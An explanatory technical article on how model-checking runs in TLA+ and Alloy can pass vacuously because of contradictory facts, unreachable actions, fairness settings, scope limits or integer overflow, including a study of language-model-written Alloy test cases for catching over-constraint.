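# Vacuous Passes and Over-constrained Models in Model Checking of Generated Designs

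## What a passing check tells you, and when it tells you little

Model checking is a method for finding mistakes in a system's design, often before anyone has built the system. An engineer writes a *design model*, a formal description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a *property*, a formula that should be true of the model. A program called the model checker then searches for a case in which the design model permits something the property forbids. It prints the case as a counterexample if it finds one, and reports success if the search ends without one.

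A passing check is harder to interpret than a failing one. A design model may have no counterexample because the design is sound, because the description does almost nothing, or because no design could have violated the formula. Engineers who write these descriptions by hand have long known about this problem. It matters more with *generated designs*, which are wholly or mostly written by a language model (an AI system that writes text and code), because the person in charge may look at little besides the last line of the checker's output.

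Most of the examples use two languages, TLA+ and Alloy. Leslie Lamport designed TLA+ for describing distributed algorithms, and its model checker is named TLC. Daniel Jackson created Alloy, which comes with a search tool called the Alloy Analyzer. In both languages, a description is a set of logical formulas, not a program. One reason, which Lamport, Matthews and colleagues give in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, is that a programming language describes one way of doing something, while a high-level design should leave room for many implementations.

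### A lock server with two clients

Take a server that lends a single lock to two clients, a and b. Its state consists of two sets, `waiting` (the clients that have asked for the lock) and `holds` (the clients that have it). In TLA+ the whole design fits in a few lines:

```
Init       ==  waiting = {}  /\  holds = {}

Request(c) ==  /\ c \notin waiting  /\  c \notin holds
               /\ waiting' = waiting \cup {c}
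               /\ holds' = holds

Grant(c)   ==  /\ c \in waiting  /\  holds = {}
               /\ waiting' = waiting \ {c}
               /\ holds' = holds \cup {c}

Release(c) ==  /\ c \in holds
               /\ holds' = holds \ {c}
               /\ waiting' = waiting

Next       ==  \E c \in Clients : Request(c) \/ Grant(c) \/ Release(c)
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there exists". An unprimed variable stands for its value before a step, and a primed variable stands for its value after the step. Request, Grant and Release are *actions*, which are named kinds of step. The first line of each is its *guard*, the condition under which the step can happen. A client can request the lock if it is neither waiting for it nor holding it, the server can grant the lock to a waiting client if nobody holds it, and a client holding the lock can release it.

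Each client is idle, waiting or holding the lock, so two clients have nine combinations of states. The guard on Grant excludes the one in which both hold the lock. The other eight are *reachable states*, meaning that some sequence of steps from the initial state leads to each one.

The server should guarantee that at most one client holds the lock at any time (mutual exclusion) and that every waiting client eventually holds it. Stating these properties exactly takes two temporal operators. In Alloy, "always F" is true in state i of a run if F is true in state i and every later state, and "eventually F" is true in state i if F is true in state i or at least one later state. TLA+ writes these operators as `[]` and `<>`. Mutual exclusion is an *invariant*, a formula that must be true in every reachable state. The second property is "always (if c is waiting, then eventually c holds the lock)"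 for every client c.

Safety and liveness properties also differ in what it takes to refute them. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a behaviour as any infinite sequence of states. A behaviour satisfies a *safety* property exactly when every finite beginning of it does, so a violation always happens at a specific point. Mutual exclusion is a safety property because it requires that something bad never happens. A *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens, is one that any finite sequence of states can be continued to satisfy. However long client b has waited for the lock, it might still get it later, so only an entire infinite behaviour can refute a liveness property.

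TLA+ also allows steps in which nothing changes, so the lines above allow the server to freeze forever while b waits. *Fairness* assumptions exclude such behaviours. Under weak fairness, an action that stays possible must eventually occur. Strong fairness also requires this of an action that keeps becoming possible, even if it is impossible in between. The lock server needs weak fairness for each client's Release and strong fairness for each client's Grant. With only weak fairness for Grant, client a can take and release the lock over and over while b waits forever, because granting the lock to b is possible whenever the lock is free but not while a holds it, and so never *stays* possible.

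In *The Specification Language TLA+*, Merz ran this experiment on an allocator that hands out sets of resources, a larger system similar to the lock server. Every request eventually succeeded under strong fairness for each client. TLC found a counterexample when he weakened the assumption to weak fairness, and another when strong fairness covered only the allocation of resources to *some* client. A liveness result always depends on such assumptions, and they can be one source of passes that tell you little.

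### How TLC reaches a verdict

TLC needs a finite case, which a configuration file supplies by giving values to the constants (here, `Clients` is the set of a and b). The file also lists the properties to check. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the search. Starting from the initial states, TLC keeps a set of the states it has found and a queue of those whose successors it has yet to compute. It repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue, computes every state that a single action could lead to, checks the invariants on the new ones, and adds them to the set and the queue. If it reaches a state from which no action is possible, called a *deadlock*, it reports an error unless the user has turned that check off. The search is breadth-first, so on a single thread the trace to a broken invariant is as short as possible.

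On the lock server, TLC would find one initial state, two states after one step, three after two steps and two after three steps, at which point the queue is empty. The 1999 version of TLC checked only invariants and deadlock. Later versions also check liveness by searching the state graph for an infinite path that satisfies the fairness assumptions but violates the property. In a finite graph, such a path must eventually loop.

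TLC found 400 distinct states in Merz's allocator with three clients and two resources, and 8,000 with a third resource. It stores a 64-bit checksum of each state, not the state itself, so it could miss a state whose checksum matches another's. For the smaller run, TLC's optimistic estimate of that chance was about 3 in 100 trillion, so the search itself is rarely the weak point of a passing check.

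Checking a design model is useful when the model has real content, but in the following example nearly all of the benefit came from checks that failed. Lamport and colleagues report on the cache-coherence protocol of the EV7 multiprocessor, which an engineer described in about 1,800 lines of TLA+. The largest cases they could practically check had one cache line, two data values and three processors, and about 12 million reachable states. Excluding simple slips, the team found about 70 errors, roughly 90% of them with the model checker TLC. Most were mistakes in translating the informal description into TLA+. Five were errors in the design or its implementation. TLC found one of these directly and helped to expose the other four, because the engineers fed its error traces to a hardware simulator.

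### How Alloy reaches a verdict

An Alloy description declares sets of featureless atoms (*signatures*), relations between them, and *facts*, which are constraints that every instance must obey. A `run` command makes the Analyzer search for an instance that satisfies the facts and a further formula. A `check` command makes it search for an instance that satisfies the facts but breaks an *assertion*, Alloy's word for a property under test. According to Practical Alloy's *Model finding*, the Analyzer combines the facts with the negated assertion and turns the result into a Boolean problem. Each possible member of a set or relation becomes a true-or-false variable, unless the bounds already settle whether it belongs. "All" becomes a long "and", and "some" becomes a long "or". An off-the-shelf solver then searches for a counterexample, which is any assignment that makes the whole formula true.

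This works only because the universe is finite. The *scope* bounds it, and Alloy's *Commands* gives the defaults, which are up to three atoms for each top-level signature and, in designs that change over time, up to ten steps. Runs are still infinite, but Alloy represents each as a "lasso", a finite sequence of states whose last state loops back to an earlier one. Client b's starvation is a lasso of four states. The server starts idle, b asks for the lock, a asks for it too, and a gets it. When a releases the lock, the server returns to the state where only b is waiting.

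The search is exhaustive within the scope. The official tutorial, Alloy's *Syntax for check statements*, calls this "complete up to scope". A passing check guarantees nothing beyond the scope, so Alloy's developers call the tool a "refuter" rather than a "prover". Users rely on Jackson's small scope hypothesis, which a contributor to the forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?* states as the claim that, for many design models, a property that can fail at all can fail in a small scope. The hypothesis is a reasonable bet about size, but it doesn't help if the facts are wrong.

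### Why success can be empty

Write S for the description, fairness assumptions included, and P for the property. In TLA+, as Merz notes, the claim that S has the property P is simply the claim that S implies P. Spelled out over behaviours b, it reads

$$\forall b:\ (b \text{ satisfies } S) \Rightarrow (b \text{ satisfies } P).$$

A statement of this form is true if no b satisfies S. It is easy to make true if very few do. It is also true, for any S you like, if every b satisfies P. Alloy's version has the same weakness seen from the other side, since nothing can satisfy "facts and not assertion" if the facts contradict one another or the assertion cannot be false. Add the finite cases that both tools work on, and there are four ways to get an empty pass:

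1. No instance or behaviour satisfies the description at all.
2. Some behaviours exist, but too few, and those that could have broken the property are among the missing.
3. The formula is true whatever the design does.
4. The checker's configuration leaves out the property, or the cases in which it might fail.

A *vacuous pass* is a successful check in which the property, or some part of it, does not affect the result. A design model is *over-constrained* if it excludes behaviours that the real system has or was meant to have.

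Even an experienced user can write a description that nothing satisfies. In *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant*, Helwer (2018) described a system that authorizes users for devices and revokes the authorization. He had joined the two actions with "and" where he meant "or". A single step would have had to add and remove the same permission, so no step could happen, but the fairness assumptions required both actions to occur eventually. No behaviour could satisfy both conditions, so TLC accepted the property that some user eventually gets access to some device. Helwer, who said he had made this slip more than once, noticed only because TLC's statistics showed that neither action had ever occurred. Lamport gives a smaller example of the same conflict, in which a counter can only go up by 1 but a fairness assumption requires it to sometimes go up by 2.

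Helwer asked whether TLC should warn users when it finds no behaviours. Merz, replying in the thread, thought the warning would be of limited use because it would miss less drastic cases.

Alloy Apprentice's *Assertion and Counterexample* (2024) gives an Alloy model that declares a set with at least one member and adds a fact that the set is empty, so every assertion passes. Even the assertion that the set has fewer than zero members passes when the same condition is added as a fact. According to the notes, users who see no counterexample often suspect that the scope is too small, and less often suspect the facts.

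Missing behaviours are harder to spot, because the description still produces plausible runs. For example, a lock server that never grants the lock satisfies mutual exclusion. HASLab's tutorial *An overview of Alloy* gives a subtler example, a trash bin with three events: delete a file, restore a file, and empty the trash. Each event needs at least one file, so nothing can happen once the last file is gone. Alloy considers only infinite runs, so it silently discards every run that reaches that point. A search for a run that ends with no files therefore found none. Adding a fourth event, in which the user does something unrelated to the trash, fixed this.

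After that repair, the tutorial checks that emptying a trash bin that contains every file leaves no files from then on. The check returns a counterexample because the first wording of the assertion wrongly included the moment of emptying. Before the repair, no run contained that moment, so the faulty assertion would have passed.

Formulas that cannot fail often look like sensible requirements. Suppose someone requires of the lock server that every waiting client is eventually waiting or holding. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so a server that never grants anything satisfies this. TLC has an error message for temporal formulas that are tautologies, but 钱晨 (2022), in *Question about "Temporal formula is a tautology" in fairness*, got it for a commit protocol whose liveness property could fail. Merz traced the error to a fairness condition on an action that changes nothing. With simpler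 fairness conditions, TLC produced a sensible counterexample in which the coordinator kept rebooting, and the tool's developers corrected the message that July.

Even with a good design model, a passing check can tell you little because of how the check is configured. TLC ignores theorems in the TLA+ file, as Merz points out in a footnote, and tests only what the configuration file lists. The choice of constants also matters. Without the condition `holds = {}` in the guard on Grant, two clients can hold the lock at the same time after four steps, but mutual exclusion still passes if this broken design is checked with only one client.

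Limits on the search are a particular problem for liveness checks. Users of TLC often add a state constraint, a condition beyond which TLC stops exploring, to keep an unbounded design finite. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, warns that such constraints can prevent liveness checks from executing, since TLC can check liveness only on infinite behaviours. For example, suppose the lock server has a counter that rises with every grant, TLC stops exploring at three, and the fairness of Grant is weakened so that b can starve. The starvation loop needs endless grants, but each grant now leads to a new state, so the loop never closes within the limit. The only infinite paths left are those in which the server eventually stops moving. TLC disregards the paths that stop while a client is waiting, because they break the fairness assumptions, and the property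 holds on the paths that stop with nobody waiting. TLC therefore reports, wrongly, that every waiting client eventually gets the lock.

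## Contradictory and over-strong constraints in Alloy

Alloy's `check` command searches for an instance that satisfies the facts but violates the assertion, so contradictory facts make every check pass. Alloy's language reference, *Lexical Issues*, calls a description without instances "almost certainly erroneous". Practical Alloy's *Behavioral modeling* recommends the usual precaution of starting with the empty command `run {}`, which searches for any instance of the facts. This detects contradictory facts, but not facts that only a trivial instance satisfies.

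### Facts that only an empty universe satisfies

Suppose someone describes which clients are waiting for which others:

```
sig Client { waitsFor: set Client }

fact EveryoneWaits { all c: Client | some c.waitsFor }
fact NoCycles      { no c: Client | c in c.^waitsFor }
```

Here `c.waitsFor` is the set of clients that `c` is waiting for, and `c.^waitsFor` also includes every client further along the chain. `EveryoneWaits` requires each client to wait for at least one client. `NoCycles` forbids circular waiting, including a client waiting for itself.

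Either fact is harmless alone, but together they leave no room for any clients. If there are n clients, start at any of them and follow `waitsFor` n times. The path has n + 1 stops, so some client appears on it twice, and the stretch between the two appearances is a cycle. Only the instance with no clients satisfies both facts. (An endless queue in which each client waits for the next would also satisfy them, but Alloy's universes are finite.)

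`run {}` finds the empty instance and reports success. Any claim about all clients now passes, even `all c: Client | c != c`, because no client can be a counterexample. A larger scope doesn't help, since the constraints rule out clients at every scope. Running `run { some Client }` exposes the problem because it finds no instance. If systems without clients don't matter, the author can also declare `some sig Client`, which rules out the empty instance and makes `run {}` fail too.

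Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues describe a common mistake in *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores*. To give everyone a unique name, users write `all p, q: Person | p.name != q.name`. But p and q can be the same person, whose name cannot differ from itself, so the formula is true only if there are no people. Letting q range over `Person - p` fixes it.

### Facts that exclude some of the intended behaviour

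Over-constraint is often only partial. According to *Overconstraint*, a page of Alloy's official tutorial, most users find these subtler cases the most time-consuming part of debugging. Under-constraint is easier to find because the unwanted cases appear as instances and counterexamples.

Some partial over-constraints build the assertion into the description. Shlyakhter and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that should elect at most one leader. A beginner declares the `leader` field with a keyword that limits it to one participant per state, then checks that no state has two leaders. The check passes whatever the algorithm does. The field should allow any number of leaders, so that only the algorithm's rules limit them.

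Another case from the same researchers took longer to understand. They described the Firewire "tree identify" protocol, in which connected devices elect one of themselves as the root of a tree. Each operation in a run was an atom that carried the node or link it acted on. The person writing the description confused operations with types of operation and declared each type with the keyword `static`, which limited it to a single atom. As a result, an operation such as adding a child could happen on only one link. With six nodes, the longest run without a repeated state had four states. The mistake came to light when they checked the claim that some node is always elected within that many states, and the check failed. Checking that at most one node is elected would not have exposed the mistake, because the extra constraint could only have made that claim easier to satisfy.

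### Emptiness caused by scope or integers

A command's scope can over-constrain a model even when the model's facts are correct. In another version of the Firewire description, Shlyakhter and colleagues added a seventh type of operation at the last minute but ran their checks with a scope of six operations. No instance could fit all seven types, so every check passed. They had believed this description was free of over-constraint.

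Integers can cause similar trouble. They have four bits by default, so they range from -8 to 7. Practical Alloy's *Working with integers* warns that raising a command's overall scope does not change this. Arithmetic normally wraps around, so three files of sizes 5, 1 and 6 have a computed total size of -4, which counts as fitting on a disk with a capacity of 4.

Wrap-around also produces false counterexamples. Milicevic and Jackson, in *Preventing Arithmetic Overflows in Alloy*, describe a check of Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph. The Analyzer kept returning "cheaper" trees whose total weight had wrapped around. Their remedy, an option called "Forbid Overflows", changes what a quantifier ranges over. "All x satisfy p" now means

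$$\forall x:\ p(x)\text{ is defined} \Rightarrow p(x),$$

where p(x) is undefined if evaluating it requires a number that doesn't fit. With this option, the check of Prim's algorithm passed for graphs of up to five nodes and ten edges, with integers from -16 to 15.

Forbidding overflows creates a new way for checks to pass vacuously, and it is harder to notice than a false counterexample because nothing appears on the screen. Practical Alloy gives the example of checking that every file is larger than 10. This is false, since no size can exceed 7, but the check passes when overflows are forbidden. The number 10 doesn't fit in four bits, so the comparison is undefined for every file and the quantifier ranges over nothing. Similarly, the size of a set of eight clients doesn't fit in four bits, so a check that relies on `#Client` skips every instance with eight or more clients, even if its scope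 is 20.

Alloy's developers and users discussed this default in the forum thread *Integer bitwidth, again*. One contributor wanted the tool to require an explicit bound whenever a model uses integers. Another agreed that the default is wrong but preferred to adjust it automatically, and offered to add a warning.

### Alloy 6 and designs that stop

Before version 6, Alloy had no built-in notion of time, so users declared a set of states and wrote a constraint relating each state to its successor. Shlyakhter and colleagues warn that no run satisfies this constraint if it applies to every state, because the last state has no successor.

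Alloy 6 has time built in but considers only infinite runs, which caused the trouble with HASLab's trash bin. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer* explains the restriction. In the last state of a finite run, "P is true in the next state" has no natural truth value. If it counts as false there, "not P is true in the next state" must also count as false, and the two formulas are no longer opposites. Infinite runs have no last state, so they avoid this problem, but a design that stops then has no instance unless its author includes a step in which nothing changes, called a *stuttering* step.

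Take the lock server with two clients and leave out Release. Each client can request the lock once, and one of them gets it. After these three steps, nothing more can happen. Suppose the Alloy version has the fact

```
fact { always (some c: Client | request[c] or grant[c]) }
```

which requires a request or a grant in every state. Every run gets stuck after three steps, so there are no infinite runs and hence no instances. Alloy then accepts the assertion that every waiting client eventually gets the lock, and also the assertion that nobody ever gets it. By default, TLC would report a deadlock here. Cunha (2019), in *bounded model checking*, a set of lecture slides on Alloy 6's forerunner Electrum, lists the lack of general deadlock detection as a drawback of allowing only infinite traces.

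In this example, `run {}` finds no instance, which reveals the problem. In less extreme cases, some runs remain. Practical Alloy's file-sharing application lets users upload, share, download, delete and restore files and empty the trash. Without a stuttering step, the only remaining runs are those where someone restores a file or empties the trash, which allows the system to return to an earlier state. The model therefore excludes a run in which a user uploads one file and then does nothing.

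Adding a stuttering step brings the missing runs back, but it also makes `run {}` almost useless as a test. Practical Alloy's first instance after this change is the initial state repeated forever, and any design with a stuttering step and a possible initial state has such a run. The useful question is whether something can happen. For the lock server, one can ask for `run { eventually some holds }`. One can also use the operator `;`, which Alloy introduced in version 6 for sequences of steps:

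```
run { some c: Client | (request[c]; grant[c]) }
```

When a model allows stuttering, liveness checks need fairness assumptions, as they do in TLA+, and modelers usually write these as facts. To ensure that deleted files disappear, Practical Alloy adds the fact `always eventually empty`, which requires someone to empty the trash infinitely often. This is safe because the `empty` action has no guard there. If `empty` required a file in the trash, the fact would exclude every run in which users eventually stop deleting files. In the lock server without Release, requiring infinitely many grants would exclude every run, with or without stuttering.

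The default limit of ten steps can have the same effect, because every trace has to loop back within that limit. A clock that goes through twelve hours and never stutters needs twelve steps to return to its starting state. Under the default limit, the clock model has no instances, so every check passes. Raising the limit to `for 12 steps` fixes this.

### What an unsatisfiable core is

When a check passes, the Analyzer reports only that it found no counterexample. Jackson (2008), in *increasing modelling confidence with unsat core*, suggested showing the user the proof instead. A solver that finds no counterexample has in effect proved that the facts and the negated assertion cannot all be true, and the proof may use only some of them. An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own.

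The Analyzer obtains one as follows:

1. It translates the facts and the negated assertion into *clauses* and records which part of the source each clause came from. A clause is a list of Boolean variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true.
2. The solver combines clauses by *resolution*. From a clause that contains x and another that contains "not x", it derives a clause made up of everything else in the two.
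3. If it ever derives the empty clause, which nothing can make true, the original clauses are contradictory. Tracing the derivation back from the empty clause gives the original clauses that it used.
4. The Analyzer highlights the parts of the source that these clauses came from.

Shlyakhter and colleagues illustrate this with a description that requires a set p to be both non-empty and empty. Suppose the universe has two atoms, and the variables x₁ and x₂ are true when the first and second atoms, respectively, belong to p. Then `some p` becomes the clause "x₁ or x₂", while `no p` becomes the two clauses "not x₁" and "not x₂". Resolving the first clause with "not x₁" leaves x₂, and resolving that with "not x₂" leaves the empty clause. If the description also requires p to be a subset of q, the proof doesn't use that requirement's clauses, so the Analyzer doesn't highlight it.

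The user can change or delete anything outside the core and the check will still pass, because the contradictory clauses are still there.

### How to read a core

Jackson's talk and the 2008 paper behind it, Torlak, Chang and Jackson's *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, associate several patterns with different faults:

| What the core contains | What it suggests |
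|---|---|
| Facts but not the assertion | The facts contradict one another |
| The assertion but no facts | The assertion is true whatever the facts are |
| The assertion and surprisingly few facts | The assertion is too weak, or a fact is too strong |
| More constraints each time the scope grows | The scope may be too small |

If a core omits the assertion, its facts are contradictory by themselves, at least in the scope checked. A core that includes the assertion doesn't show that the facts are consistent. Shlyakhter and colleagues point out that contradictory facts always have a core without the assertion, but the solver may return a different one.

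In the waiting-clients example, the assertion is in every core. The two facts are satisfied only by the empty instance, so they lead to a contradiction only when the negated assertion requires a client to exist. A user who checked only whether the assertion was missing from the core would not notice the problem. The better clue is that the core for any claim about clients contains the same two facts and nothing about what the claim was supposed to test.

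One of the researchers on the 2008 paper made a mistake of this kind while describing resolution proofs in Alloy. The researcher checked that no set of clauses has both a satisfying assignment and a refutation, meaning a derivation of the empty clause. The check passed, but the core included the assertion without the definition of a satisfying assignment, which should have been essential. This happened because the description allowed no refutations. Every refutation needed an edge from some clause to a clause derived from it. But the rule for edges applied to any two clauses, including a clause paired with itself, so an edge could exist only if its starting clause resolved with itself. Such a clause would have to contain both a variable and its negation, which another fact ruled out. After the researchers corrected the rule, the check still passed, but the core now included the full definitions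 of clauses, refutations and satisfying assignments.

Shlyakhter and colleagues found a similar error in a small model of a web cache. The assertion was that fetching a page always returns a fresh copy. The core left out the whole line on how the cache is updated. One fact required every server to hold only fresh pages, and caches counted as servers, so the facts already included the property being checked. The model's author introduced the mistake when simplifying a longer version that kept caches and servers apart.

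Torlak and colleagues also show the effect of a small scope by checking the false claim that edges in a refutation never lead back to its starting clauses. The claim passed in a scope of 2, with a core that contained only the assertion and the definition of edges. As they raised the scope, the core grew to include more of the description, until a counterexample appeared at a scope of 5. For a true claim, the core usually stops growing as the scope increases.

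### Recycling core extraction

Cores are useful only if they are small. The method that Shlyakhter and colleagues introduced maps the solver's core directly back to the source, but a solver's proof often uses clauses it doesn't need. In his 2008 talk, Jackson described the resulting cores as too big to be useful.

A simple remedy is to remove one constraint at a time and run the solver again. The constraint stays out if the rest are still contradictory, and goes back in otherwise. After every constraint has been tested, the core is *minimal*, meaning that removing any one constraint would make the rest satisfiable. There may still be another, smaller core. This method is slow because each run of the solver starts from scratch.

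Recycling core extraction, an algorithm by Torlak and colleagues, saves work in two ways. It starts from the core given by the solver's first proof, which is already smaller than the full description. When it removes a constraint, it also keeps every clause that the solver derived without using that constraint. If the empty clause is among them, the constraint is unnecessary, and the algorithm can drop it without running the solver. Otherwise, the solver continues from those clauses. Torlak and colleagues proved that the result is always a minimal core if the solver terminates.

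They tested the algorithm on 21 problems, 15 from a library of theorem-proving benchmarks and six that come with Alloy. The older method's cores were on average 2.4 times as large as the minimal ones, and they included at least half of the original constraints in 20 of the 21 problems, compared with seven for the minimal cores. In a 59-constraint Alloy description of a hotel, the older method highlighted 53 constraints and the new one 29. Recycling was on average about 10 times as fast as the one-at-a-time method, and 29 times as fast on the problems that were hardest for that method. On two medical problems with 41 constraints each, the one-at-a-time method had not finished after an hour, while recycling took 176 and 85 seconds.

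These figures measure speed and size. Only a handful of cases show whether cores help people find mistakes, and Shlyakhter and colleagues report mixed results. Core extraction immediately pinpointed one mistake, a scope of six for seven operations. With the single-atom operations in the other Firewire description, it helped the researchers trim the description but never located the fault.

A third case shows that a large core is only weak evidence that a description allows every legitimate run. Iolus is a scheme for sending encrypted messages to groups divided into subgroups. When someone joins or leaves a subgroup, its server gives the current members a new key. The description mistakenly required the members of the *entire* group to share the new key, which excluded many legitimate runs. A check that outsiders cannot read the group's messages passed, and the core contained most of the description,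 because the surviving runs still included many that could have broken the property. The assertion and the rules for steps dropped out of the core only when the researchers limited the check to runs with at least three key servers.

Cores are also easy to overlook. Alloy's guide to them explains that to see one, the user has to select the solver "Minisat with Unsat Core" and then click a link in the message panel. Only the slowest of the three minimization settings guarantees a minimal core. By default the Analyzer highlights whole top-level constraints, so one bad clause inside a long fact doesn't stand out unless the user chooses a finer setting.

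Jackson recommended using `run` commands to generate sample scenarios. This works well against over-constraint, but he noted that it cannot reveal a weak assertion or a scope that is too small. Unsatisfiable cores complement `run` commands because they can help with those problems too. They are also the basis of proof-based coverage measures.

### Predicates instead of facts

Some of these problems are easier to avoid than to diagnose. Wayne, in *Don't let Alloy facts make your specs a fiction*, recommends writing most constraints as predicates, which are named formulas that apply only where a command uses them. In his package manager example, a beginner adds a fact that forbids a package from depending on itself, because that makes no sense. But a user can write such a dependency into a configuration file, and the package manager should reject it. With the fact in place, Alloy never generates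 such a file, so no check can test whether the package manager rejects it.

When an assumption is written as a predicate, it appears explicitly in the check, as in `check { no_cycles implies some_property }`. The modeler can then easily remove it to see whether the property needs it, or ask for an instance that violates it. Seater (2004), in *Core Extraction and Non-Example Generation*, developed the second idea into a technique that explains a constraint by the solutions that would appear or disappear without it. He notes that deleting the constraint and looking at a new solution isn't enough, since the constraint may have allowed that solution all along. The command `run { not no_cycles }` gives an instance that the constraint excludes if the constraint is a predicate, but can't find one if it is a fact.

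However, predicates do not prevent vacuous passes. If EveryoneWaits and NoCycles become predicates, an assertion of the form "if both are true, then P" still passes for every claim P about all clients. Predicates still help because forgetting one usually leads to a counterexample that the author will notice, while an unwanted fact silently removes counterexamples. Each command also lists the assumptions it relies on, which helps someone reviewing a generated design.

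The advice also doesn't cover constraints in declarations. The limit of one leader and the single-atom operations in Firewire both came from keywords in signature or field declarations, which apply to every command just as facts do. Wayne himself accepts using facts to leave a problem out of the description on purpose, exclude cases of no interest, speed up a slow analysis, and express relationships that Alloy's declarations cannot. Even the constraint in the package example would be a reasonable fact if another program checked the files first. The advice is sound as a default, but each description still needs `run` commands for the cases that should be possible.

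### Test instances written by a language model

Writing those cases by hand is tedious. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, studied whether a language model could write them from the requirements alone. Each test is a `run` command that specifies one complete instance, including the value of every signature and field. The command should find the instance in a positive test, which describes a situation the requirement allows, and find nothing in a negative test, which describes a forbidden one. A positive test that fails reveals over-constraint. In the example of the waiting clients, a positive test with two clients, one waiting for the other, would fail because the second client isn't waiting for anyone.

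Cunha and Macedo took 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", from four small exercises on Alloy4Fun, a web version of Alloy that checks students' answers against a hidden correct solution. They asked GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, for three positive and three negative tests per requirement, 258 in total. They counted a test as valid if it was syntactically correct, was consistent with the exercise's earlier requirements, and gave the right result on the correct solution.

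With several worked examples in the prompt, 247 of the 258 tests (96%) were valid, for a total of $3.56. With one example, 79% were valid, and with none, 46% were, mostly because of syntax errors. Two repetitions with the best prompt gave similar results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81% and the cheaper GPT-5 Mini 67%, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B rarely produced correct syntax.

To see whether the valid tests catch mistakes, the researchers ran them on thousands of wrong answers from students. They included only the requirements for which every generated test was valid, between 34 and 41 of the 43 depending on the number of tests. With one positive and one negative test, the tests missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong answers to a requirement. This fell to 9.9% with three of each and 6.4% with five of each. Even with five of each, the tests caught every wrong answer for only five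 requirements.

A common wrong answer to the enrolment requirement shows how tests can miss an over-constraint. Many students wrote that no professor is enrolled in any course, forgetting that in this exercise a professor can also be a student. GPT-5's sample tests were a student enrolled in a course, which should be possible, and a non-student professor enrolled in two courses, which should not. The wrong answer passes both. Exposing it requires a positive test in which someone is both a professor and an enrolled student.

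The detection rates combine answers that exclude too much with answers that allow too much, so they give only a rough idea of how well the method finds over-constraint. The exercises are also small and involve no behaviour over time, and the mistakes were made by students, not language models. Encouragingly, GPT-5 rarely got positive tests wrong; of the 14 tests that contradicted the correct solution over the three runs, 13 were negative.

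Nine of those 13 were for the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". In the correct solution, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5, like many of the students, took them to be all other professors. On that reading, a professor who is also a student could not enrol in any course. If the same language model writes the facts and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way in both, and tests like these would then pass on the over-constrained model.

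## Unreachable actions, deadlock and tiny state spaces in TLA+

TLA+ has no facts in Alloy's sense, but a wrong guard can do the same damage. A single mistyped symbol can prevent an action from ever happening. TLC then never explores the states reachable only through that action, and may miss violations there.

### Two broken lock servers

Suppose the author of the lock server types `#`, which means "not equal", where `=` belongs in the guard on Grant:

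```
Grant(c)   ==  /\ c \in waiting  /\  holds # {}      \* should be holds = {}
               /\ waiting' = waiting \ {c}
               /\ holds' = holds \cup {c}
```

No client holds the lock at the start, so no client can ever get it. Clients can still request it, which leaves four of the eight reachable states: no client is waiting, only a is waiting, only b is waiting, or both are. Mutual exclusion passes because `holds` is always empty. The liveness property fails because a client that requests the lock waits forever. Strong fairness for Grant doesn't help, because Grant is never enabled.

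Now repair Grant and suppose that the slip is in Request instead:

```
Request(c) ==  /\ c \notin waiting  /\  c \in holds  \* should be c \notin holds
               /\ waiting' = waiting \cup {c}
               /\ holds' = holds
```

Only a client that already has the lock can ask for it, so no action is ever enabled and the initial state is the only reachable state. Mutual exclusion passes again. This time liveness passes too, because the property concerns waiting clients and there are none.

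TLA+ Toolbox's *Model Checking Results Page*, a help page for TLC's graphical interface, describes a common error in which an action isn't possible when it should be, and says this violates liveness properties but not safety properties. The broken Grant fits that description, but the broken Request doesn't violate the liveness property, because a property of the form "if P, then eventually Q" cannot fail when P is unreachable. Many liveness properties have this form.

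### The deadlock check

TLC's deadlock check catches both mistakes. With the broken Grant, TLC reaches the state in which both clients are waiting, finds no possible action, and reports an error. With the broken Request, it reports a deadlock in the initial state. TLA+ always allows steps in which nothing changes, but the deadlock check ignores them because TLC looks only for successors that Next itself provides.

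TLC checks for deadlock by default. According to TLA+'s *TLC Model Checker*, the command-line option `-deadlock` disables the check, despite its name, and so does the line `CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE` in the configuration file. There are good reasons to disable it, since TLC treats an algorithm that computes its answer and stops as deadlocked. But anyone who reviews a generated design should look for `CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE`, because the language model may also have written the configuration file.

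The author can also silence the check from inside the design model, by adding a step that changes nothing:

```
Next       ==  \/ \E c \in Clients : Request(c) \/ Grant(c) \/ Release(c)
               \/ UNCHANGED <<waiting, holds>>
```

Every state is now its own successor, so TLC reports no deadlock. It still finds four states with the broken Grant and one with the broken Request. A more careful author would allow the extra step only when nobody is waiting or holding the lock. TLC would then report the deadlock caused by the broken Grant, but it would still miss the one caused by the broken Request, because the only state in that model is the idle one, where the extra step is allowed.

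In a larger design, an unrelated action can hide the deadlock. Suppose the server with the broken Grant also has a heartbeat, a bit that can flip between 0 and 1 whatever the clients do. An action is then enabled in every state, so there is no deadlock. TLC finds eight distinct states (four combinations of waiting clients times two values of the bit), which happens to be the number for the correct server without a heartbeat.

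No step was possible in Helwer's system for authorizing users, so the default check would have reported a deadlock in the initial state. He saw no error, presumably because he had turned that check off.

### Other routes to a small state space

If no state satisfies the initial condition, TLC has nothing to explore and no property can fail. This happens, for example, when Init requires `holds` to be both empty and equal to `{a}`. In Levchenko's thread in *Digest for tlaplus* (2021), Merz explains that users can recognize this problem when TLC shows a total of 0 distinct states.

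The values of the constants matter too. With an empty set of clients, the correct lock server has one state, and both properties hold for every client because there are none. A message queue with capacity 0 blocks every action that sends a message. Starting with tiny values is sensible because it reveals simple mistakes quickly, but a pass at that size is little evidence of how the design behaves with two clients or a queue that can hold a message.

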